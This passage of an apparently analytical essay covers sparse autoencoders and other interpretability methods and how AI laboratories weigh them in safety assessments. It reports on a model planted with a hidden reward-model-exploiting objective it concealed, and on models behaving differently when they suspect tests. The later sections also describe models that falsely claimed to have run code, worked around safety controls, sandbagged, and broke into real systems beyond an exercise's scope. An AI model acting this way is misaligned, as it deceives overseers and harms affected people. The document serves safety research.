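In 2023 two teams, one of them at Anthropic, applied SAEs to small language models and found latents for things like DNA sequences and legal terms. Much bigger dictionaries followed in 2024. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were ever active, and 16 million for GPT-4. Google released more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, which took over 20 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet came from an SAE, and Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of the model with that direction turned up.

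### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

A good measure of success should give a low score when there is nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia family of open language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the real models. The labels scored close to chance only in a control where the same word got a new random vector each time it appeared.

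The latents from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. This makes sense, because even a random network gives the same word similar activations. A latent that responds to a single word is also easy to label. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models but not in the random ones. So the SAEs probably did pick up something the trained models had learned, which the usual scores did not reflect.

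The difference is much clearer in board games, where researchers know what a network ought to represent. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs trained on a network that learned chess from game records. The best SAEs scored 0.85 out of 1 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a random network of the same design. Linear probes scored 0.98.

### Looking for 3,200 known features

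In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and aimed for 20 active at a time, so a perfect dictionary was possible. A feature counted as recovered if its dot product with some direction in the dictionary was above 0.8.

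When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost no features. One recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four then explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent.

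Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of feature activity. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well while missing most features, and is most likely to miss the rare ones.

The experiment shows that good reconstruction is poor evidence of a correct dictionary. But the 9 per cent figure is not an estimate of how much SAEs find in real models, because the experiment has more interference than a realistic setting. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is √(20/100), or 0.45. With 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, which is closer to real use, it is 0.26.

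### Nearly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, by preventing parts of the SAE from learning. In one version they fixed the dictionary at random directions. In another, each direction could move, but only while its dot product with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. In a third they fixed the encoder's weights. These are the results for one design with 160 active latents:

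| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Detecting a concept with five latents | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The editing test swaps some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

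Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 on detection and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE on both. But the two baseline scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across all their models and baselines, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

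The baseline that did best at editing was also less random than it sounds. A direction with a dot product of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a dot product of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.02, so these dictionaries could still learn a lot. When the directions were fixed, the editing score fell to 0.55.

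The result for labels is harder to dismiss. Labels scored 0.87 for the best baseline and 0.90 for the trained SAE, so a high label score is very weak evidence that the dictionary is right.

### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs that other researchers had already trained. They reproduced the basic results. One latent responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

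Other latents fit their labels less well. One labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on 97 per cent of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that such frequently active latents are real features, in which case the label may be wrong here.

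Steering was sensitive to small changes in strength. A tennis latent changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer at a factor of 1, and to tennis only at a factor of 2. A latent about coffee and health produced coffee at a factor of 5, tea at 6 and broken grammar at 8.

Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how common such failures are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use the method for safety. That is fair, since a user who sees only the label can't tell which kind of latent it belongs to.

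*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes a small test of three latents that seemed to represent reasoning in Gemma 3 12B. Strengthening them never improved the model's accuracy. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 38 per cent to between 14 and 33 per cent.

### Simple probes usually do better

If SAEs find a model's real concepts, their latents should be good for detecting those concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this by comparing probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes on the activations. It focused on four conditions where SAEs might be expected to help: few examples, unbalanced examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. According to Shi and colleagues, the SAE probes did worse on average in each condition, though they won on some datasets. Another comparison found that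 SAEs were not competitive with prompting, further training or simple average-difference directions, either for steering or for detecting concepts.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. The first author was Lewis Smith, the critic of the strong feature hypothesis. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga describes this as the turning point in the field's opinion and says the team moved to probes instead.

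An ordinary probe has two advantages here. Its training examples specify which property to detect, and it can use the whole activation, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### What SAEs leave unexplained

Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in its activations. Researchers call the remainder "dark matter". For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues found that the unexplained share depends on the number of latents *m* roughly as

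0.186 + 2.708/*m*^0.317.

This gives 31 per cent for 16,384 latents, 25 per cent for 131,072 and 22 per cent for a million. If the trend continued, no dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6 per cent, however large, though a better training method might remove that limit.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear formula can predict much of an SAE's reconstruction error from the activation itself. This suggests that the SAEs had missed some ordinary linear features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this reading with SAEs trained only on clinical text, which left a smaller error that was harder to predict linearly. The rest of the error may include curved features, or features active too often for a sparse method to capture.

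Even a small reconstruction error can matter a lot. When OpenAI's researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their largest SAE, the model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Variance is also a poor guide to what a model uses. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that devoted 593 latents to a direction with almost no effect on the model's output after the first token. They also report an Anthropic experiment that split the activation for a concept into two parts. One part, chosen for its influence on the model's later words, held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping it for the matching part of another concept's activation brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the other part.

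### The case for SAEs

agarriga thinks the disappointment has gone too far, despite admitting that SAEs were no help in their author's own research. On this view, the random-network results mainly show that automatic labelling is still bad, and it should improve as language models get better at writing specific descriptions.

*Position* (2025) defends SAEs on different grounds, arguing that people should use them to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. Most of the comparisons in which SAEs do worse than probes start from a concept that someone has already named and collected examples of, and a probe can't be used until someone has done that.

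The best example of such a discovery probably comes from OpenAI's *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025). The researchers studied models that began to misbehave in many ways after training on a narrow set of bad examples. By comparing SAE latents before and after this training, they found one for a toxic persona, and steering with it made the misbehaviour stronger or weaker. Because they tested the latent by intervening on it, the result doesn't require the dictionary to be complete or every label to be right.

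SAEs can also make a model's calculations easier to follow. In a study of how a small model matches verbs to their subjects, about 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. However, the researchers had to include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra part of their diagram, and removing it severely disrupted the model.

The strongest recent evidence concerns whether different SAEs find the same things. SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often learn different features, and features in small dictionaries seem to split into narrower ones in larger dictionaries. Both facts suggest that the dictionary reflects the researcher's choices. Peng and colleagues proved that, if the linear representation hypothesis holds in a suitable form, SAEs of increasing size should recover more and more of the same features, starting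 with the most common. They drew three predictions from this and tested them on two models that turn texts into vectors:

1. Many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.
2. SAEs trained on different texts should share features. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, an older method.
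3. Broad features that split in medium-sized SAEs should return in large ones. A feature for words beginning with "a" did this.

These predictions were novel and went against what most researchers believed. The third is the weakest, because the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use more latents at once. The first two are impressive, since chance would almost never produce matches this close in thousands of dimensions. But the shared features could still come from the texts rather than the model. Features for common words might also persist across SAEs trained on a random network, and running the same test on such a network would show whether they do.

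Better training might reduce disagreement between SAEs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) changes the training method so that separately trained SAEs agree more often. Agreement needs its own test because SAEs that perform well on other measures may still have features that fail to reproduce, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

### Newer methods

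Besides probes, many researchers now use transcoders, which imitate what part of a network does to an activation instead of rebuilding the activation. Anthropic uses them to draw diagrams of how a model reached an answer. In one 18-layer model, 39 per cent of the influence in these diagrams, weighted by strength, still passed through reconstruction errors. Anthropic's researchers said the diagrams gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

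Another approach, parameter decomposition, splits up the network's weights instead of its activations. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 version that researchers applied to a 67-million-parameter language model. The researchers varied the number of available components from half to four times the usual number, and each time about 6,500 to 7,000 stayed in use. With transcoders, the number in use grew with the size of the dictionary. We would expect a stable count if the method had found parts that the network really has. But the researchers could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically, and nobody has yet tried the method on a large model.

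### Real structure or a flexible fit?

Enough circles can follow almost any path, and a big enough dictionary has some of the same freedom. A rough calculation shows how much. Take any activation of length 1 in 2,304 dimensions, and 73,728 completely random directions:

1. The dot product of the activation with a random direction is typically 1/√2304, or about 0.021.
2. The best 160 directions are the top 0.2 per cent. Their dot products are about three times the typical size, or 0.066.
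3. Add these 160 directions together. Along the activation, the sum has length 160 × 0.066, or 10.6. The parts that point elsewhere mostly cancel, and leave a length of about √160, or 12.6.
4. Rescaled to the best length, the sum reproduces 10.6²/(10.6² + 12.6²) of the activation's squared length, which is 41 per cent.

Korznikov and colleagues measured 43 per cent when they fixed the dictionary at evenly distributed random directions. A dictionary not fitted to the model can therefore reach about half of the trained SAE's 85 per cent.

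The other half does reflect something real about the activations, and so do the chess results and the features that persist across dictionaries. Some SAE latents therefore seem to be like Ptolemy's two circles, which matched real motions, and others like the extra circles that anyone could add to improve a fit. The most common features are the most likely to be real. Neither a latent's label nor the SAE's overall score is enough to tell which kind it is.

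A test that could tell them apart would have four parts:

1. The network should represent something that researchers can check independently, such as the position of the pieces on a board.
2. Researchers should write down what a latent responds to, and what changing it will do, before they look.
3. They should repeat the procedure with a random network and with a random dictionary.
4. They should include cases where the easy clues are missing.

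The last part can greatly change the result. In the chess study, SAEs on the network's first layer seemed to reconstruct the board fairly well, scoring 0.52. But most pieces spend much of a game on their starting squares, and when the researchers left those squares out, the score fell to 0.01. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent check in the standard tests for language models.

Researchers have tried some of the other parts on language models. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports some success at predicting the side effects of steering, but the predictive signs differed between models. In GPT-2 small, another team edited a few latents to change which of two people the model named as receiving something. Trained dictionaries did this much better than random ones, which is good evidence that training had found directions the model uses for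 that task.

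## How laboratories should weigh safety conclusions from interpretability

AI laboratories already use evidence from inside their models to judge how safe those models are. Anthropic has published the most about this, mainly in system cards, the reports on testing that it releases with each new model.

### A hidden objective planted on purpose

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an exercise with a language model that they had deliberately given a bad objective. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a program that scores the language model's answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these supposed flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit flaws that appeared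 only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the objective, using SAEs, searches of the data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

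It is hard to tell how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data, which included the documents about reward models. Three successes are also too few to estimate a success rate reliably. If such teams found the objective only half the time, all three would still succeed in one exercise out of eight. Every team studied the same altered model, so the exercise did not measure how often teams would wrongly flag a normal model.

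A newer tool makes the contribution of the internals clearer. SAEs have taught researchers a lot, but, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts it, such tools "don't speak for themselves", because somebody still has to interpret the output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, put activations directly into words. Their tool has two parts, which both start as copies of the language model under study:

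1. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt activation match the original. In the finished tools, the match accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

AI agents with this tool found the root cause of the bad behaviour in Marks's model more often than agents with other tools did. They could succeed without the training data, so in this case the activations held enough information to identify the cause.

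Researchers who use a natural language autoencoder have to assume that a text good enough to rebuild an activation also describes it truthfully, but not that features are directions or that only a few are active at once. Nothing in the training guarantees that the descriptions are truthful, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the description might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a detail is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens, so they look for themes and repeated details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* adds that researchers can't be sure even an implausible description is false. If the text is a recipe and the description mentions dogs, the model probably wasn't representing dogs, but researchers can't rule it out.

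### Does a model behave well only because it suspects a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for directions linked to this recognition, suppressed them and reran tests of the model's behaviour. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, cites this work as a good example of useful research, and notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that simple steering was more effective here than complex methods.

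Anthropic routinely runs such checks. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company looked for unspoken suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview and studied whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, deception rose more sharply than it had in any earlier model. The company called this moderately concerning and released the model.

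These experiments need very little theory. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress a direction, its good test results depended on something that the direction affects. Researchers can be less sure what that something is. The direction might carry general caution as well as suspicion of a test, so suppressing it would make the model more reckless whether or not it suspected one. Suppressing unrelated directions of the same size shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect, but not what the original direction means.

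Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check the verbal descriptions against the model's real beliefs, which nobody can observe. They found that the descriptions mentioned a test more often for transcripts of tests than for real conversations, and less often after they had rewritten a test to be more realistic. So the descriptions track something about tests. But a model could represent a text as artificial without expecting anyone to judge its answer, and representing a text as artificial might affect its behaviour differently from expecting to be judged.

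### The system cards of late 2026

Anthropic used the same tool on Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), a version of Claude acting as an investigator read transcripts alongside descriptions of the activations. It looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

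In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The model had no means of running code, so the transcript alone showed that the statement was false. The descriptions at those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which added evidence that the model was not simply confused.

In another transcript, from a simulation of many months, the model supported a user who had become very dependent on it. It behaved well and kept directing the user towards friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but one description of the model's internal state called its reply a "reward-model scoring example". This evidence made the good behaviour less reassuring.

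Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns pointed to significant misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend. This conclusion is limited because the investigator mostly examined an early version of the model, and only transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged. The sample would not have included a problem that never produced suspicious behaviour.

Versions of Claude were also involved at nearly every stage, as the subject, the verbalizer and the investigator. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, which discusses an earlier model, argues that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic found a small bias of this kind in Mythos 5.1, which graded bad transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

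Most of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from its behaviour. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated investigations, reviewed training data, monitored the model's use inside the company, and tested whether it could complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. In the internal use it monitored, Anthropic caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 per cent of cases.

Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Ten months earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic changed the rating because of a series of real incidents, not because of anything found in the activations.

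Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. An outside company had built the exercises and told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the exercises were online by mistake. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, and Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

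The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had already reported in its June system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake, and its interpretability analyses had indicated that the model was aware these actions were "transgressive". But the overall rating changed only in response to the incidents.

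The rating has stayed at "low" since then, both in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, and in the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The November results make the behavioural tests harder to trust. An investigator used interpretability tools to review transcripts of simulated tests, and an AI judge scored how strongly the readings linked the model's suspicion of being tested to something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10. The figures for three earlier models were 36, 35 and 32 per cent.

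cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction is not obvious, because a model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse. Some of Mythos 5.1's transcripts fit this pattern, in that the model took an unauthorised action and the descriptions suggested it considered the environment fake. An AI judge's reading of the descriptions can't settle how the suspicion affected behaviour, but suppressing the suspicion and repeating the test could help.

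Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the "low" rating but objects to how Anthropic reaches such ratings: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Without a stated rule for combining the evidence, readers cannot tell how much a different interpretability result would have changed the rating.

### The positions of Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that working out what models are thinking seems like "a task of overriding importance". In 2025 he set the company a goal of being able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

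The company's formal argument for safety depends on interpretability much less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that severe misalignment that affects a model everywhere and that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. It gives four reasons:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to produce bad models makes it somewhat unlikely.
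- The training that these particular models went through makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Interpretability is one part of such assessments. In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, the analysis of activations takes up about 4 of the alignment chapter's 49 pages. An older Anthropic risk report also gave interpretability a supporting role, listing "exploratory interpretability" next to tests of sabotage and of the model's written reasoning as grounds for thinking the model could not have undermined its own assessment.

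Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they would fail independently. These four overlap, because Anthropic's good experience with earlier models presumably rests on assessments that used many of the same methods. A method that misses a kind of misalignment in one model may miss it in the next, and the company would then count the same error as two separate reasons for confidence. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* also notes that sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is inherently hard to detect, and that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK institute's incident when it published the report.

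The report argues that the models are probably safe. It also argues that monitoring and sandboxing, which means running a model where it can't reach other systems, would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if that claim were wrong. These protections are worth having whichever theory is true, as clean drinking water was in Farr's London.

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks concrete safety problems and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller problems with a checkable answer. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and to design something more complex only when those fail.

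Writing in a personal capacity, Nanda had already argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) against relying on interpretability alone. He does not expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of checking a superintelligent system, whether by interpretability or any other method. One of his reasons is that it is hard to prove a negative. Researchers can test whether a model has a particular mechanism for deception, but showing that it has none is far harder, because they may have missed one.

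Nanda still thinks the work is worth funding as one of several layers of defence. He believes people came to see interpretability as the only reliable way to catch a deceptive model partly because they noticed the flaws in behavioural tests but did not hold interpretability to the same standard. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision, which he once shared, is probably dead. But *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* also quotes him as saying that the field had "already achieved things that I think are genuinely useful for safety".

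Both laboratories therefore treat interpretability as one kind of evidence among several. They disagree mainly about how reliable it could become. A decision about an existing model depends on exactly what the laboratory concludes from each finding, regardless of who is right about interpretability's future reliability.

### Ranking safety claims by what they assume

One set of experiments can lead people to any of the claims below. Each needs more assumptions than the one above it.

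| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Adding this direction changes this behaviour | Researchers ran the experiment with suitable controls |
| This probe detects X on inputs like those tested | The test examples had correct labels and resemble the inputs that matter |
| This feature means X everywhere | The feature keeps one meaning in situations nobody has tried |
| No dangerous feature is active | The method can recognise every dangerous feature whenever it appears |
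| All features have been checked | The list is complete, and features account for everything the network computes |

The four signs that would have helped earlier scientists judge a result can also help laboratories judge a safety conclusion from interpretability: independent methods lead to it, it holds outside the conditions it was fitted to, it still follows without its most doubtful assumption, and its errors show no pattern.

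**Adding this direction changes this behaviour.** This claim does best on the third sign, because the observed change in behaviour stands even if the model doesn't store features as directions. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description of the model's activation, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a direction, and added that direction to the model's activations. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This agrees with earlier evidence, from a different method and model, that language models plan their rhymes.

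The claim does less well on the other two signs. Steering that works on one set of prompts often fails on others. Some failed completions here, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", suggest that the edit changed only part of the plan. A 50% success rate shows that the direction matters, but it is far too low for a safeguard.

**This probe detects X on inputs like those tested.** This claim also doesn't depend on the linear representation hypothesis, since a probe can detect X even if X has no direction of its own. Researchers can check the claim independently, for example by training a second probe on different examples. They can also test the original probe on new topics, languages and conversation lengths, and see whether its mistakes cluster in any of them.

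It is hard to find inputs like those that matter. To collect examples of deception, researchers usually have to instruct a model to lie or set up a situation that encourages it to. A model that deceived people for reasons of its own might have quite different activations. The claim about the probe would then still be true but would not cover the case the laboratory is worried about.

**This feature means X everywhere.** The coffee latent that responded to "coffin" shows how this claim fails on the second sign. A label describes the passages somebody looked at, but a model in use processes many others. The false details in natural language autoencoders' output also tend to fit the theme of the text, which makes them easy to believe.

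A laboratory can avoid most of the risk by making a narrower claim. For that transcript, the conclusion that Mythos 5.1 knew it had not run the simulation is fairly trustworthy, because the model plainly hadn't run it and the descriptions at several points agree. It would be much riskier to conclude that the model is honest wherever such descriptions are missing.

The conclusion that no dangerous feature is active rests on finding nothing, which is also what happens when a method can't detect the danger. SAEs tend to miss rare features, which may include those for dangerous plans. A second SAE trained on ordinary text does not provide an independent check, because both may lack the same feature for the same reason. The conclusion also depends on its most doubtful assumption, that the model would represent any danger as a feature. If it doesn't, there is no feature to find. SAE errors also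 follow a pattern, which suggests that the dictionary is missing ordinary features too.

Laboratories should at present give no weight to the claim that **all of a model's features have been checked**. None of the signs supports it for any large model. The claim depends on the strong feature hypothesis, and nobody has an independent count of a model's features to compare with the list. The argument in Anthropic's risk report does not rely on it.

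### Why a clean result is weaker evidence than an alarm

A hypothetical example shows how much doubts about the assumptions matter. Suppose a laboratory trains 1,000 models, 100 of which have a hidden objective. An interpretability method flags 90 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

1. Of the 100 models with a hidden objective, 90 set off the alarm and 10 do not.
2. Of the 900 normal models, 45 set it off and 855 do not.
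3. So 865 models pass, and 10 of them have a hidden objective. For a model that passes, the chance has fallen from 10 per cent to about 1.2.
4. The alarm goes off for 135 models, and 90 of those have a hidden objective, which is 67 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the method's assumptions hold for this kind of objective, and that the method detects nothing if they fail. Suppose also that the real detection rate when they hold is 60 per cent, because the 90 per cent came from unusually easy test cases. The overall chance of detection is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The middle row of the table shows the effect of doubting only the assumptions.

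| Overall chance of detection | Chance of a hidden objective if the model passes | Chance of a hidden objective after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 63% (0.7 × 90%) | 4.1% | 58% |
| 42% (0.7 × 60%) | 6.4% | 48% |

In the bottom row, a pass lowers the chance of a hidden objective only from 10 per cent to 6.4, while an alarm still raises it to 48, which is ample reason to investigate. Doubt about the framework weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from an alarm. The factor by which a pass reduces the odds of a hidden objective falls from 9.5 to 1.6, while the factor by which an alarm increases them falls from 18 to 8.4.

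A pass is informative only if the method would have caught the problem, so its value depends on how often the method misses one. When the detection rate drops from 90 to 42 per cent, the share of problems missed rises almost sixfold, from 10 to 58 per cent. The value of an alarm depends on the detection rate itself, which only about halves.

This assumes that the false alarm rate stays at 5 per cent. If bad labels raised it to 20 per cent, an alarm would mean only a 19 per cent chance of a hidden objective. But people can check an alarm by reading the transcript, steering the model or looking through the training data, whereas a pass gives them nothing in particular to follow up.

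Improving the method would also help only up to a point. Even if it caught every hidden objective when its assumptions held, it would still miss every one in the 30 per cent of cases where those assumptions failed. A pass could then lower the chance of a hidden objective only to 3.4 per cent, and running the method on more transcripts would not lower it further.

Adding a different kind of test would help. Suppose the models that passed at a detection rate of 42 per cent then take a mediocre behavioural test, which catches half of those with a hidden objective and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the others. The chance that a model passing both has a hidden objective is again about 3.4 per cent, so adding the second test achieves about as much as perfecting the first, as long as the two fail for unrelated reasons. But their failures might be related. A model that recognises tests could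 behave well during the behavioural one, and its objective might be inactive during those same tests, so that the interpretability method has nothing to find.

### Where the comparison with history breaks down

Interpretability researchers have some advantages that Carnot and Farr lacked. They can record every number in a network, run the same input twice, and change one part while keeping everything else fixed. They can also build networks in which they already know what there is to find. For example, Anthropic can plant an objective in a model and count how many teams find it. Carnot could not make a world in which heat was a fluid to see whether his reasoning would come out differently there.

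Laboratories could therefore measure the detection and false alarm rates in the example above instead of inventing them. They would need many models with different kinds of planted objective and a similar number of normal models, and the investigators should not know which is which. The measured rates might not apply to objectives that nobody planted, because researchers usually plant an objective with a short burst of training on specially written material, which may leave clearer traces than an objective that developed gradually.

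In other ways interpretability researchers are worse off. They have to repeat their tests on each new model, and Anthropic published system cards for new models on 1 and 22 September 2026 and again in November. Even for a single release, the version they test may not be the final one. The September analysis used activations from an early version of Mythos 5.1, and training continued afterwards.

Unlike heat, a model can also change in response to being measured, because developers can train it on the result. Suppose a probe finds signs of deception and the developers train the model until the signs disappear. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have come to represent deception in a way that the probe does not detect. The training rewards both outcomes equally. Developers can avoid this problem by discarding the model and starting again. In the example, if they trained new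 models from scratch until one passed, its chance of having a hidden objective would still be 6.4 per cent. If they trained against the detector, the detection rate could fall by an unknown amount.

Models can also react to being studied. Cholera did not spread differently when Snow was counting deaths, but Mythos 5.2 often seems to adjust its choices when it suspects a test. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This result does not show that a model can control its activations in the same way, but it does mean that a laboratory should not assume a model is unaffected by being studied.

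### The danger of throwing away useful evidence

Someone might object that this caution would have ruled out much of the good science in the historical cases. Nobody has a true theory of how large neural networks work. If laboratories had to wait for one, they would ignore nearly everything interpretability has found, much as an engineer in 1830 would have had to ignore Carnot's theorem. They would then depend on behavioural tests, which have serious faults of their own.

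An incident with Claude Opus 4.6 supports the objection. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. When one of them replied in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool produced descriptions suggesting that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led them to look at the training data, where they found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The tool makes many mistakes, and its descriptions may be wrong about much of what goes on in the model, but anyone with access to the training data could confirm the faulty examples without relying on the tool.

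A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to making research justify itself in advance, and asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. This is a good argument for letting people pursue ambitious interpretability, but it has no bearing on whether their findings so far justify releasing a model next week.

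Ranking claims by their assumptions lets a laboratory use a steering experiment or a well-tested probe even if the linear representation hypothesis turns out to be false, provided that the laboratory concludes only what the test showed. The objection would succeed against a rule that allowed only findings from a true theory, but ranking does not impose that rule. How much evidence a laboratory needs also depends on what it plans to do. A doubtful reading is a good enough reason to spend an afternoon looking through training data, or to delay a release. To remove a safeguard because a reading showed no problem, a laboratory would need to have measured, on the current version of the model, how often the method detects the kind of problem the safeguard is meant to stop.

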